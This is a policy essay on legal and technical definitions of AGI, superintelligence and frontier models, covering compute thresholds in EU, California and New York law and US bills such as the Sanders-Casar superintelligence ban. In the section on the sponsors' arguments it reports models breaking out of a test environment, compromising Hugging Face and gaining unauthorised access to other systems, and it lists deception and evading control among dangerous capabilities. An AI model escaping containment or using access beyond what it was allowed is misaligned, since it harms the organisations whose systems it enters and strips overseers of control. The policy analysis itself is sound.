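- Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies and AlphaFold does not.
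- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do this across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and o3 qualify and GPT-4 does not.

These thresholds are much lower than the one for full AGI. A system that worked alone and matched ordinary experts in law, programming and chemistry would probably be strong in all three properties, while full AGI requires matching top experts at essentially everything. Starting strict rules below the danger point makes sense, but the appendix labels this tier "AGI" too, so the essay has two standards for the term.

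Some of the examples are also debatable. Aguirre counts MuZero as general, although it cannot read and Google DeepMind built it to learn board games and Atari games.

### The limits on computation

Aguirre proposes one limit on the computation used to train a model and another on how fast it runs. Early versions of his essay left both numbers blank.

| | *Close the Gates*, later revision | *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 |
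|---|---|---|
| Training limit | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Running limit | 10^16 FLOP per second | 10^20 FLOP per second |
| What the limits should prevent | SGPAI | Superintelligence |

The earlier limits were tight. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, and the training limit was five times that. Aguirre estimated that GPT-4 used 560 trillion operations per token and would need to generate about seven tokens a second to keep up with human thought. At that rate it would use roughly 4 × 10^15 operations a second, so the running limit would have let GPT-4 run at about two and a half times human speed.

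The 2025 running limit is 10,000 times higher and would let the same model run at about 25,000 times human speed. The training limit rose only tenfold, to a level that Aguirre said no existing model had reached. A cluster operating at the running limit would reach the training limit in 116 days.

The looser limits on computation have a more modest aim. By 2025 Aguirre described computation as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and he doubted that a limit would prevent AGI unless it was set quite low. He therefore relies on liability and licensing to deal with AGI and keeps the limits as a backstop against superintelligence. The limits apply to every model, so a weather model that used too much computation would also be illegal.

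The rules for counting training computation matter as much as the limit itself. Developers often train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. If only the small model's training counted, a company could build a model far over the limit and sell a cheap copy that was officially under it. Aguirre's rules add the large model's training computation to the small one's total, along with any computation used to prepare data. They don't count failed attempts that developers discarded.

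Algorithms can become more efficient however computation is counted. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed for the same image recognition result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If advanced AI improved at that rate, a model that took 10^27 operations to train would take about 10^26 two and a half years later. Aguirre accepts that a fixed limit would not be useful for long in that case, and his plan lets an international agency lower it.

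### Whether autonomy is a capability

Adding autonomy to the definition is the biggest change from 2023, when the sentence defining SGPAI didn't mention it. Autonomy is also the most disputed of the three properties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that every definition of an AI agent includes autonomy, but that the field has no standard way to measure it.

One view is that autonomy describes how people set a system up. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. To show that autonomy can vary independently of ability, the paper describes five ways the same agent could handle a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. For example, the agent might ask the user to approve each step, or it might just deliver a finished report. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*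 (2025) similarly places agents on a sliding scale, with autonomy rising as users give less input and developers write less of the code that controls what happens.

On this view, a definition of capability should leave out autonomy, because limiting a system's autonomy doesn't make it less capable, just as a surgeon doesn't become less skilled when a hospital requires a second signature. Morris and colleagues left autonomy out of their grid for similar reasons.

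Aguirre's appendix avoids much of this objection by including systems that someone "can easily" make autonomous. It measures whether a system would succeed if people left it alone, which is a capability. A model confined to a chat window could therefore have strong autonomy even if no one had ever let it act.

But this makes the oracle in the third row of the earlier table hard to build. Aguirre already wrote in the 2023–24 table of missing abilities that a software wrapper could turn language models into agents. In his 2025 examples, GPT-4 still lacks strong autonomy, presumably because it wasn't good enough at long tasks. Newer models can often complete the hours-long software tasks that METR sets, and the same kind of model also answers single questions in a chat window.

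Whether today's agents qualify is still arguable, because Aguirre doesn't specify how many steps a task must have or how often the system must succeed. Lassiter and Bent wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous agents were not yet in operation, but "strong" autonomy requires less than that, and Aguirre's examples include self-driving vehicles.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) suggests measuring an agent's inherent ability to work alone separately from how much autonomy an organisation should allow it. Its ability scale has five levels, with advanced coding agents one level from the top. An agent's ability rating informs how much autonomy it should get but doesn't determine it. For example, a bank could allow a very able agent to draft payments but not to send them.

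Both measures are useful in law. A regulator deciding whether a company may train a model can consider only its expected abilities, because nobody has set the model up yet. Once the model is in use, a rule that ignored permissions would treat the bank's cautious arrangement the same as one that let the agent move money freely. Aguirre's tiers have separate requirements for training and deployment, but the same three properties trigger both.

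Anyone claiming that a capable, general model is passive would have to show that modest changes could not make it act. Aguirre admits that this may be hard, because pushing one of the three properties very far tends to raise the others. One of his suggestions is to train "myopic" models that are deliberately poor at planning. But a model that plans poorly would probably also struggle with long proofs and complicated legal cases, so it might no longer count as highly intelligent.

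## Highly capable foundation models, frontier models and compute thresholds

Aguirre proposed limits on computation to stop companies from building a future kind of AI. Legislators in Europe and the United States have put similar thresholds into law only to decide which current or soon-to-be-released models need extra rules. Some American bills and statutes define AGI or superintelligence, but the main laws on today's most capable models instead use the terms "foundation model", "general-purpose AI model" and "frontier model". The definitions of these terms require much less of an AI than most definitions of AGI do.

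### From foundation models to highly capable ones

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, introduced the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks, for instance by fine-tuning (training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset). One of its examples is GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and could do "a passable job" on many tasks it hadn't been trained for. The definition doesn't compare the model with people, so a model can qualify without being especially good at any task.

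Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) added a comparison with humans. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, they define such models as those that do well at many different kinds of cognitive task, "often performing the tasks as well as, or better than, a human". The paper is about when developers should let anyone download a model, which is a serious decision because developers can't recall a model once people have copies, and users can remove its safeguards.

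Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI groups "highly capable foundation model" with terms for AI beyond the human level, which is odd given the word "often" in its definition. SGPAI has to match people at nearly all tasks, and HLMI, as defined in the surveys of AI researchers, has to beat workers at every task. A highly capable foundation model could do worse than people at a third of its tasks, or perhaps half, since "often" has no figure. It is also unclear whether "often" refers to the share of tasks or the share of attempts at each task, and the definition doesn't specify which human the model is compared with.

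By 2026 this definition no longer separated one leading model from another, because they all meet it or all fail it, depending on the test. On GDPval, GPT-5.5 did at least as well as professionals in 84.9% of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.7 in 80.3%, so both surely meet the definition's requirement of "often". On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 succeeded at 6.3% of projects and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, so both surely fall short of it. The term still separates leading models from weak foundation models such as GPT-3 and from narrow systems such as chess programs.

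Seger and colleagues wrote about "highly capable foundation models" and avoided the term "frontier model" because the frontier moves. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model comes out. They thought some highly capable models would be too risky to release, at least at first, but they didn't propose keeping all of them private. They wanted a risk assessment to inform each release decision.

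### Frontier AI as a matter of danger

Earlier the same year, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples of such capabilities include enabling a non-expert to design and make a new biological weapon, and evading human control through deception. They don't specify how capable a model must be to count as "highly capable", and they don't require it to reach any particular human level. A model that was weak at writing and chess could qualify if it was good enough at attacking power grids.

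The most important word in this definition is "could", because Anderljung and colleagues wanted companies to take precautions before anyone knew what a model could do, and a definition limited to proven dangers would have applied too late. They suggested assuming that the next generation of the most advanced models might qualify, and proposed using very large amounts of training compute as an initial way to identify those models. They expected to refine this filter later, since better data and algorithms also improve models. Once a dangerous ability had appeared in one model, regulators could also look for smaller training runs likely to reproduce it.

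Anderljung and colleagues' definition leaves out narrow systems, however dangerous. When researchers asked one such system, built for drug discovery, to find the most toxic molecules it could, it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would regulate such systems with more targeted rules.

They also conceded that their definition was not precise enough for regulation. Maas describes three ways to make "frontier model" more precise:

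- A fixed amount of training compute. This is a useful reference point, but it may not correspond reliably to the abilities that matter.
- A comparison with the most capable existing models. This counteracts people's tendency to get used to rapid progress, but regulators would have to keep updating it, and dangerous models could drop out as better ones appeared.
- A list of dangerous capabilities. This is less likely to go out of date, but someone has to design tests that can detect or predict the capabilities in advance.

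Maas considers definitions based on dangerous capabilities the most promising for regulation. Legislators have mostly chosen compute.

### What the law counts

The EU's AI Act has two classes of model. One is the general-purpose AI model, which has "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't set a standard for competence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that a precise list of tasks isn't feasible and instead use an indicator: the model took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Evidence about the model can overrule the indicator in either direction. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 operations to train.

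The stricter class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The comparison is with other AI rather than with people. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of models in this class must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

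A provider can try to rebut the presumption, for example by using benchmark results to show that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission does not accept good safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, because the provider still has to keep assessing and managing the risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

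Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026, but according to the National Law Review, the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

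California's Senate Bill 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its definition of a foundation model, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarises, is close to Stanford's but adds that the model must be designed for "generality of output". The law keeps the word "frontier", but its definition does not mention dangerous capabilities or compare the model with others. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

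New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a more complicated definition. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a frontier model had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final, amended version follows California on which models it covers. The amendment also defines large developers by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

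| | EU: general-purpose | EU: systemic risk | California: frontier | New York: frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above | 10^23 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Ability in the legal wording | Competent at a wide range of tasks | Matches the most advanced models | Adaptable to a wide range of tasks | As in California |
| Can evidence about ability overrule the number? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
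| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable | Enforceable | Signed September 2025 | Takes effect January 2027 |

### Estimating a model's training compute

The European Commission gives a formula for large language models of the "dense" type, in which every parameter helps to process every token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

- C is the training compute, in operations.
- P is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens the model trains on.

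The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations.

Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. The table compares this model with two real but unnamed models from the Commission's guidelines.

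| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | 10^23 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Below | Below | Below |
| Commission's Model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | Above | Below | Below |
| Imaginary model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Above | Below |

The hypothetical model falls well within the EU's stricter class but used only about a third of the compute needed to count as a frontier model in California.

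Training compute and parameter count can lead to different classifications. Model A has six times as many parameters as Model C, but it trained on far less text, so it falls below the 10^23 compute threshold, which Model C exceeds. The AI Act's preamble treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose, which would support classifying Model A as general-purpose.

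A company can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves. Suppose the company uses 10,000 chips that can each do 989 trillion operations a second and run at half that speed on average. Training the hypothetical model would take about 84 days. Training would cross the EU's lower threshold in under six hours and the systemic-risk threshold after 23 days.

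The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. This margin doesn't affect the hypothetical model, but a company that reports 9 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California's total also includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The imaginary model would become a frontier model under California's definition if the company followed pretraining with more than 6.4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning.

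### Why regulators like compute

Lawyers want a legal definition to be precise, practicable and flexible, and to cover neither too much nor too little. Maas adds a suggestion from the literature that developers should be able to tell in advance whether a model will qualify. Compute meets this last criterion very well, because a company has to reserve chips before a large training run and so knows roughly how many operations the run will use. The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate compute before they start training. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, they have two weeks to notify the Commission.

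No test of ability can do this, because a model must exist before it can be tested. Developers can forecast benchmark scores from smaller models, and the Commission accepts such forecasts as evidence in a rebuttal, but a forecast is easier to dispute than a count of operations. Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which small companies can calculate without hiring evaluators.

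### How the link to ability weakens

The price of a given level of ability falls quickly. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that an equally powerful model was theoretically available for about a tenth of that, $450,000, by September 2022.

Cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms contributed to this drop, but they cause opposite problems for a compute threshold. Cheaper chips let more companies afford 10^25 operations, so the threshold starts to cover models that are no longer exceptional. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so capable models can stay below the threshold. Raising it would exclude more of the unexceptional models but also miss more of the capable ones.

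Evidence suggests that the EU's thresholds now cover many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in July 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with 10^23 operations, and another 126 that might have been. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months. The 10^25 threshold is supposed to indicate "the most advanced models", but it is hard to see how all of these could be among them.

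The effect of better algorithms is harder to measure. Aguirre cited a 2.5-fold yearly improvement for image recognition. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations when California's governor signed SB 53 would take about a third as many 15 months later, when New York's law takes effect. Language models may improve at a different rate.

Epoch AI more recently estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of using a model, so it doesn't show how fast a training threshold goes out of date. But it suggests that an ability found only in expensive models one year may be cheap the next, when many more people can use or misuse it.

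Reinforcement learning also complicates compute thresholds. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models showed that o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o at about the same pretraining loss. This is a strong objection to a threshold based on pretraining alone, but a weaker one to the EU and California thresholds, which also count reinforcement learning. Even so, an operation of reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than an operation of pretraining, so two models with the same total number of operations can differ greatly. The laws also don't count the operations a model uses to answer questions, although many models give better answers when they compute for longer.

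Distillation creates a gap that companies could exploit. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger "parent" model. It does count the compute used to generate private training data, including any the developer throws away. Suppose a company uses the imaginary model to write 2 trillion tokens and trains a smaller model, with 40 billion parameters, on those and 13 trillion others:

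| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the data | 2 × 400 billion × 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Training the smaller model | 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 5.2 × 10^24 |

The smaller model used only about half the compute needed for the EU's stricter class, although it learned from a model that used more than three times the threshold. Aguirre's rules would add the parent model's training compute, bringing the total to 4.1 × 10^25. The smaller model might still fall into the EU's stricter class, because the Commission generally treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model, and it can designate a model that is below the threshold. New York's original definition addressed distillation directly, but the state seems to have dropped that clause when it adopted California's definition.

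Maas gives an older example of such a loophole. The Outer Space Treaty banned countries from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", as a stand-in for keeping them out of space. The Soviet Union then developed a system that could put nuclear weapons in space without technically putting them in orbit.

A numerical threshold can fail even when nobody looks for a loophole, as in Maas's example of the 1990s export controls on computers. The initial limit was 195 million operations a second, about a five-millionth of what a modern chip can do. Despite repeated updates, the controls became steadily worse at keeping computing power from US adversaries, and may have harmed national security by holding back American companies. The only problem in that case was that computers became faster, but a training threshold can also become outdated as algorithms improve and make each operation more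 useful.

### What defenders say

Compute thresholds are usually defended as a way to select models for closer examination, which does not require compute to track ability closely. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable criterion at present. Anderljung and colleagues likewise proposed it only as an initial filter. On this view, mistakes in selection are tolerable if closer examination can correct them.

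This is a good defence of the EU's threshold. The provider of a weak model that exceeds 10^25 operations can present evidence to have it removed from the stricter class, although it must meet the obligations while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a powerful model that stays below the line. The defence works less well for California, which does not assess models further after applying its threshold. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model there even if it performs poorly, while a more capable one trained with 9 × 10^25 is not.

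Defenders also point out that governments can update the numbers. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. It changed the lower threshold before the rules applied. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that a draft of the guidelines used 10^22. The Commission raised this to 10^23 after deciding that the draft figure relied on several unrepresentative small models that academics and non-profits had trained for research.

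Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to use its power to revise the 10^25 threshold, but that by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. There is a reasonable case for caution, because companies plan training runs long in advance and want to know which rules will apply.

California made its definition harder to update. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general adjust it by regulation, but an analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of that power among the changes made to satisfy opponents. Instead, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definition every year and makes recommendations to the legislature, which does not have to follow them.

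Under New York's original cost test, the effective compute threshold would have risen as chips became cheaper. At $1 per 10^18 operations, $100 million buys 10^26 operations. If the price halved, a model would need more than 2 × 10^26 operations to exceed $100 million. But the test would not have accounted for better algorithms, and cost is harder to verify than operations, especially when a company owns its chips and decides for itself what an hour of their use is worth.

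Laws like California's reserve most of their duties for companies with large revenues, which also spares small developers much of the burden of a badly placed threshold. But revenue is even less closely related to a model's ability than compute is. California's legislators seem to have recognised this, since they accept in the law's opening findings (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk too. Seger and colleagues avoided the word "frontier" for the same reason. The EU could designate such a model, whereas California would need to pass another law.

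## AGI and superintelligence in United States bills and statutes

Compute thresholds let legislators regulate powerful models without defining AGI or superintelligence, but three federal texts from 2025 and 2026 use those terms. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which is law, requires the Pentagon to plan for AGI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill, would have the government test advanced systems and study whether they could become superintelligent. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, also a bill, would make it a crime to build superintelligence.

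The wording gets somewhat tighter as the consequences get more serious. Section 1535 doesn't define AGI at all, whereas the ban sets a threshold, though one that many researchers would associate with AGI rather than superintelligence.

### A Pentagon committee on AGI

Section 1535 became law on December 18, 2025. It gave the Secretary of Defense until April 1, 2026 to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, chaired by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Four of the committee's six duties mention AGI in the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*. The committee must make policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also examine which technologies could lead to AGI,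 whether adversaries are pursuing it and how to defend against their use of it.

The section defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. It takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2018 defence act. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* describes that definition as five distinct formulations.

Senator Mike Rounds's earlier bill for a very similar committee, *S. 2604* (2025), defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks. The committee in the enacted section has almost the same members and the same deadlines, but Congress removed AGI from its name and omitted the definition.

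Rounds's definition would have left much unclear, since it doesn't specify which humans it means, and "potential" might cover a system that still needed years of work. His bill also limited the committee to AGI, so a member could have objected that a new system was outside its remit. The enacted version, section 1535, depends less on the term because the remit covers anything more advanced than existing AI, whether or not it is AGI.

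The bigger risk may be that the committee does very little. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the committee has no dedicated staff or budget and may meet only three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027. As of June 30, 2026, they had found no public document showing that the Pentagon had set it up.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's three conditions

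Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, in September 2025. Under the bill, an AI is superintelligent if it meets all three of these conditions, or if someone could easily modify it to meet them:

- Autonomy: it can "operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time", with broad goals and in open-ended settings.
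- Performance: it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- Self-modification: it may be able to change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

The performance condition in Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of superintelligence is very close to Rounds's definition of AGI, but the other two conditions make their definition stricter. A system that outperformed every scientist in the world but couldn't alter itself would not be superintelligent under S. 2938, though it might well be under Bostrom's definition. The self-modification condition is hedged, however, so a coding agent that can rewrite the software it runs on might already meet it.

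These conditions have little effect because the bill bases its penalties on training compute. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused, or deployed its system anyway, would pay at least $1 million a day.

The programme would use the definition of superintelligence only when reporting its findings. Officials would help Congress determine whether systems could become superintelligent and, if superintelligence seemed likely to arise, propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". Misclassifying a system could lead to bad advice, but not directly to a fine.

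LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill after its referral to a Senate committee on the day the senators introduced it.

### The Sanders-Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23 (S. 5493 in the Senate). It would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution.

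A system is superintelligent under the bill if it passes either of two tests. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the time of the announcement, worded them roughly as follows:

- The performance test: the system's capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it so that they do.
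- The disempowerment test: the system is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

The wording seems to have changed before the bill was introduced. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the performance test in the bill text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also describe AI that exceeds human ability, and neither mentions AI that only matches it. In all three articles, the disempowerment test also covers the destruction of humanity. But these are journalists' paraphrases, so the bill may still cover AI that only matches people.

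| Text | Term | Breadth | Performance threshold | Other conditions | What the definition triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535 | AGI | Not defined | Not defined | None | Planning by a committee |
| Rounds's bill | AGI | Most cognitive tasks | Match humans | Potential is enough | Planning by a committee |
| S. 2938 | Superintelligence | Most domains or tasks | Match humans | Autonomy and possible self-modification; easy modification counts | Study and advice to Congress |
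| Sanders and Casar's summary | Superintelligence | A broad range of domains or tasks | Match humans | Easy modification counts | Prohibition |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, as reported | Superintelligence | Most domains or tasks | Exceed humans | None reported | Prohibition |

The last two rows cover only the performance test, and a system that doesn't meet that test could still be illegal under the disempowerment test. None of the definitions specifies a reference group beyond the word "human".

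### A superintelligence ban with an AGI threshold

Sanders and Casar's performance test does not require AI to surpass humans by a wide margin, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence "greatly exceeds" human performance and the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence refers to AI that "significantly" outperforms all humans. The test is much closer to Google DeepMind's Competent AGI, which must reach the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. It also resembles OpenAI's charter definition of AGI, except that the charter covers only economically valuable work and requires a high degree of autonomy.

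Suppose we divide human thinking into 100 domains, and an AI matches a typical person in 60 of them and does worse in the other 40. It would count as AGI under Rounds's bill. The ban as summarized would prohibit it, but the ban as introduced apparently would not, because the AI doesn't exceed human performance in any domain. If it became slightly better than a typical person in those 60 domains, both versions of the ban would prohibit it.

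Suppose the AI reaches human level in only 30 domains. It isn't AGI under Rounds's bill unless it has the potential to improve, because 30 isn't "most". But 30 could easily be "a broad range", so the AI might still be illegal under the summary's wording. On that reading, a system could be superintelligent without being capable enough to count as AGI.

Replacing "a broad range" with "most" therefore helped. Replacing "match or exceed" with "exceed" probably matters less in practice, because AI tends to perform clearly better or clearly worse than humans.

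### Whether the ban covers models on sale today

Whether today's models pass the performance test depends on which humans the bill means. If it means ordinary adults, the leading models very probably meet the summary's wording and may well meet the introduced version's too. GPT-5.5 matched or outperformed professionals in most comparisons on GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, and no ordinary adult could do professional work in all of them.

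If the comparison is with professionals, both sides have a case. A prosecutor could cite GDPval, although its headline figure includes ties, which would not count as exceeding human performance. A defence lawyer could answer that even the best models have failed most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The two sides could also dispute whether video editing and bookkeeping each count as one domain or several.

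The summary's phrase about easy modification also makes a model's harness, the software built around it, important. Early trials of ARC-AGI-3 showed that a custom harness can greatly raise a model's score. If adding one is an easy modification, a developer has to consider everything a customer might build around the model. The summary also doesn't specify for whom the modification has to be easy, and a change that takes an OpenAI engineer an afternoon may be impossible for most customers.

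The disempowerment test is harder to apply. It has no reference group or list of tasks, so a narrow system could pass it by being good enough at making viruses. Nobody has shown that a model on sale today could disempower humanity. Nobody can safely run the full test either, so evaluators can only test separate abilities, such as hacking or persuasion, and estimate what a system could do by combining them. The summary also mentions "undermining" the US government, which is a lower threshold, since a very effective disinformation system might do that without coming anywhere near disempowering humanity.

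Another part of the bill is more likely to catch current models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system needs only one of them to be illegal. According to Reason and Roll Call, they include the ability to:

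- "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Under this bill, the ability to self-modify is enough on its own, whereas S. 2938 makes possible self-modification one of three conditions that a superintelligence must meet. The deception criterion may be even broader, since a poker program that bluffs well can deceive humans, though the bill's exact wording may exclude such cases.

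When they introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar wrote that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw the systems leading companies are developing now, and the quoted text is hard to read any other way.

The phrase "greatly accelerate" leaves a little more room for argument than "automate", which, as Reason points out, has no adverb to dispute. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration. Suppose progress rose from one unit a year to two, and AI was responsible for more than half of the extra unit. Without AI, progress would have been less than 1.5 units, so AI made it more than a third faster.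 A court might or might not decide that this counts as "greatly".

Other parts of the bill suggest that its sponsors intended something narrower. The bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Companies could then develop advanced AI under a charter from the department. If nearly every advanced model had a banned characteristic, the department would have very little to license. Sanders and Casar also wanted the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to fix a model instead of destroying it. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. However, a court would start with the text of the law rather than its sponsors' intentions.

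### What the sponsors and critics argue

The sponsors mainly argue that companies are already losing control of their systems. According to MeriTalk's summary, their evidence includes OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that models broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Sanders's office added that major AI companies had said they would pause if their technology became too hard to operate safely, but had done nothing meaningful to back this up.

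The models in these incidents were not superintelligent, so the incidents are evidence that AI can escape control before it exceeds humans in most domains. This is a good reason for the bill to restrict hacking ability, but a weaker reason for it to ban systems that are better than people at most things, since a system could be better at tax law, translation and chemistry without being any harder to control.

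To argue for the ban itself, the sponsors rely more on what might happen next. Sanders asked whether people really want to develop a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". Cappelletti reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

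Reason objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The sponsors have a reasonable answer, because they modelled the prison terms on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which people are forbidden to build even if they never use them. But the comparison also exposes a weakness in the bill, because a physicist can identify a nuclear weapon from its parts, whereas two experts could examine the same AI and disagree about whether it exceeds humans in most domains.

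Reason also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness generally means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Developers often can't predict a model's capabilities before training it, so a company might have to worry about prosecution even if it meant to build a system below the threshold.

Others object to the policy more than the wording. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek such agreements, and Sanders cited the nuclear treaty between Reagan and Gorbachev as a precedent.

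President Trump opposes slowing AI development and sees it as a race with China. The week the bill was introduced, he told the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. If that usage caught on, a ban on superintelligence would sound like a ban on all AI.

### Schuett's six criteria

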